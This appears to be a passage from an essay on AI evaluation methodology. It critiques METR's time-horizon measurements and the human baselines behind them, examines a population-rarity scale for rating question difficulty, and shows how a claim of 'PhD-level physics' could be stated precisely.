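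The choice of workers matters at least as much as their number. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so using highly skilled workers makes tasks count as shorter and lowers the models' time horizons. But METR's workers were also new to each task, and people who know a project well can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes, so calling it "a two-hour task" means little without specifying who would do it.

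*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much the human completion times affect METR's results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become 28 hours or 5. METR also leaves out people who failed when it calculates a task's length. If two workers finish a task in two and three hours and two others give up after five, the recorded length of about 2.4 hours is too short for the group as a whole. Accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

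The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. This answers much of Witkin's objection that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger workers. If it did, the error would differ between short and long tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

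Hours measure human work on a ratio scale, but equal ratios of hours needn't mean equal increases in a task's difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon grows quickly where difficulty is nearly flat hasn't necessarily improved faster than one whose horizon grows slowly where difficulty rises more steeply.

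METR's results are also limited because its original tasks had to be ones a computer could mark. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or changing conditions. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI does far worse on real work than the charts suggest. It relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which described in November 2026 how the company's researchers use AI agents. In October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing one kind of code.

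These figures put the 50 per cent point at two or three hours, compared with METR's 16 for a different model. Messier work probably explains some of the gap. But if OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the company's systems, they aren't comparable with METR's contractor hours. Dividing 16 contractor hours by 5 to 18 gives 0.9 to 3.2 maintainer hours, so the choice of workers alone could explain the whole gap. The conversion is rough because the factor comes from a small set of repairs to one organisation's software.

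It couldn't explain slower growth, which Naam also claims for June to October at 80 per cent success. Over a longer period, OpenAI's figures look much like METR's. From March to October, success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 per cent. On a logistic curve with β at 0.86, this means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two points and a borrowed β, but it doesn't support the view that progress on real work has lagged.

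### Levels based on the world's population

Time horizons work for tasks that people finish in a measurable time, and so far these have mostly been software tasks. Romero and colleagues designed their rarity scale for any ability. It sets a question's level by the share p of the world's people who could answer it.

First, a language model rates what a question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the model follows written descriptions of the levels. A question may demand a lot of knowledge but hardly any attention.

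Romero and colleagues next estimate p. In one of their examples, 15-year-olds in an international school test had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 per cent succeeded. The researchers give a language model the question, this result and a description of the pupils, then ask it to estimate what share of all people would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

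The estimate gives the level

L = −log_B(p)

where the base B is the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. The basic version uses 10. If one person in 50 can answer a question, its level is

log 50 / log 10 ≈ 1.7

Romero and colleagues found that 10 is wrong for many abilities. When they compared the rated demands with the estimated success rates, each extra level of knowledge reduced the share of successful people by a factor of only about 5.1. With that base, the same question has the level

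log 50 / log 5.1 ≈ 2.4

Neither the question nor the number of people who can answer it has changed, so a "level 2" in knowledge means one person in 26, compared with one in 100 for a base of 10. The base is about 17 for attention and close to 1 for comprehension, meaning that success in comprehension hardly fell as the rated demand rose. The formula would divide by zero if the base were exactly 1, so the comprehension scale needs new questions or new descriptions before anyone can use it.

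The paper also uses a version with an offset:

L = log_B(√B / p) = 0.5 − log_B(p)

The offset adds 0.5 to every level. With base 10, a question that one person in 50 can answer then has a level of 2.2, and one that everybody can answer has a level of 0.5 instead of 0. The offset preserves the differences between levels but changes their ratios. Without it, a question that one person in 100 can answer has twice the level of a question that one in 10 can answer (2 against 1). With it, the levels are 2.5 and 1.5. Anyone who quotes such a level therefore has to give both the base and the version of the scale.

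The greatest weakness is the estimate of p. Romero and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They gave language models the results of part of a sample, such as the younger test-takers, and asked for the success rate of the whole sample. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. This was better than using the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate, which would have been off by about 7 points on average.

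On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 0.12 to 0.16. The models' estimates correlated with the true success rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the language models made the estimates worse. Romero and colleagues expect better models to solve this problem, but for now it casts doubt on the method where countries and school systems differ most.

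An error of 0.03 also matters much more for hard questions. If the true share is 50 per cent and the estimate is 53 per cent, the level changes from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true share is 2 per cent and the estimate is 5 per cent, it falls from 1.7 to 1.3. An error of the same size in the other direction would make the estimated share negative and the level undefined. Errors may well be smaller for rare abilities, but the reported averages don't show this. The check also only tests extrapolation from part of a sample to the whole sample, which is a much smaller step than extrapolating from American students to everyone alive.

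For now the scales are most useful for everyday abilities that have been tested in large, varied groups. They are a poor choice for graduate physics, where p would be tiny and based on a language model's guess.

### Rewriting "PhD-level physics"

"This model has PhD-level physics" names a subject and a degree. It leaves open what the model did, which physicists it did it better than, and whether anyone tested them. A high score on GPQA Diamond supports part of the claim, but the people behind the human average answered only questions in their own fields. With invented results, a statement that meets the requirements could read:

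> In May 2026 we gave model M and 60 physicists the same 50 unpublished problems from first-year graduate courses. The physicists had finished their doctorates within the past five years. We recruited them through 12 universities and paid them $600 each, plus $10 per correct answer. Everyone had ten minutes per problem, a calculator and no internet. M solved 42 problems in a typical run (84 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 71 to 92). The median physicist solved 33, and the middle half solved between 29 and 38. M scored higher than 54 of the 60. We did not test experimental work or the choice of research problems.

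The problems come from courses that every physicist takes, so each person can fairly attempt all of them, and M competes with individuals instead of a panel of specialists. Fifty problems at ten minutes each take more than eight hours, which is about as much as one can ask of a volunteer in a day or two. This limit on the number of problems is why the interval for M's score is so wide. M beat 54 of the 60 people, which puts it at the 90th percentile of this sample. But with so few people, M could beat anywhere from about 80 to 95 per cent of all such physicists, even if its score of 42 were exact.

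This statement would suit a university that wants to use M to check graduate homework. It would not help a laboratory that is considering hiring fewer physicists much, because M might do very well on the homework and fail at most of the laboratory's projects. The laboratory should take some of its own finished projects, record how long its staff needed for each part, and see which parts M can complete, at what cost and with how much correction.

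In ordinary conversation, a rough analogy is good enough if any reasonable choice of people and tasks would lead to the same decision, or if a mistake would do little harm. "It plays chess better than the world champion" is sufficient because the task is clear and the best programs are so far ahead that no choice of human players would change the answer. It is also fine to tell a student choosing a chatbot for revision that one of them explains mechanics like a good undergraduate tutor, because she can turn to her textbook if it explains something badly.

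The same words would be too vague for a contract under which the chatbot replaced the tutors. The college would need to know whether the chatbot notices when a student is lost. "Like a good undergraduate tutor" suggests that it does, although perhaps nobody has checked.
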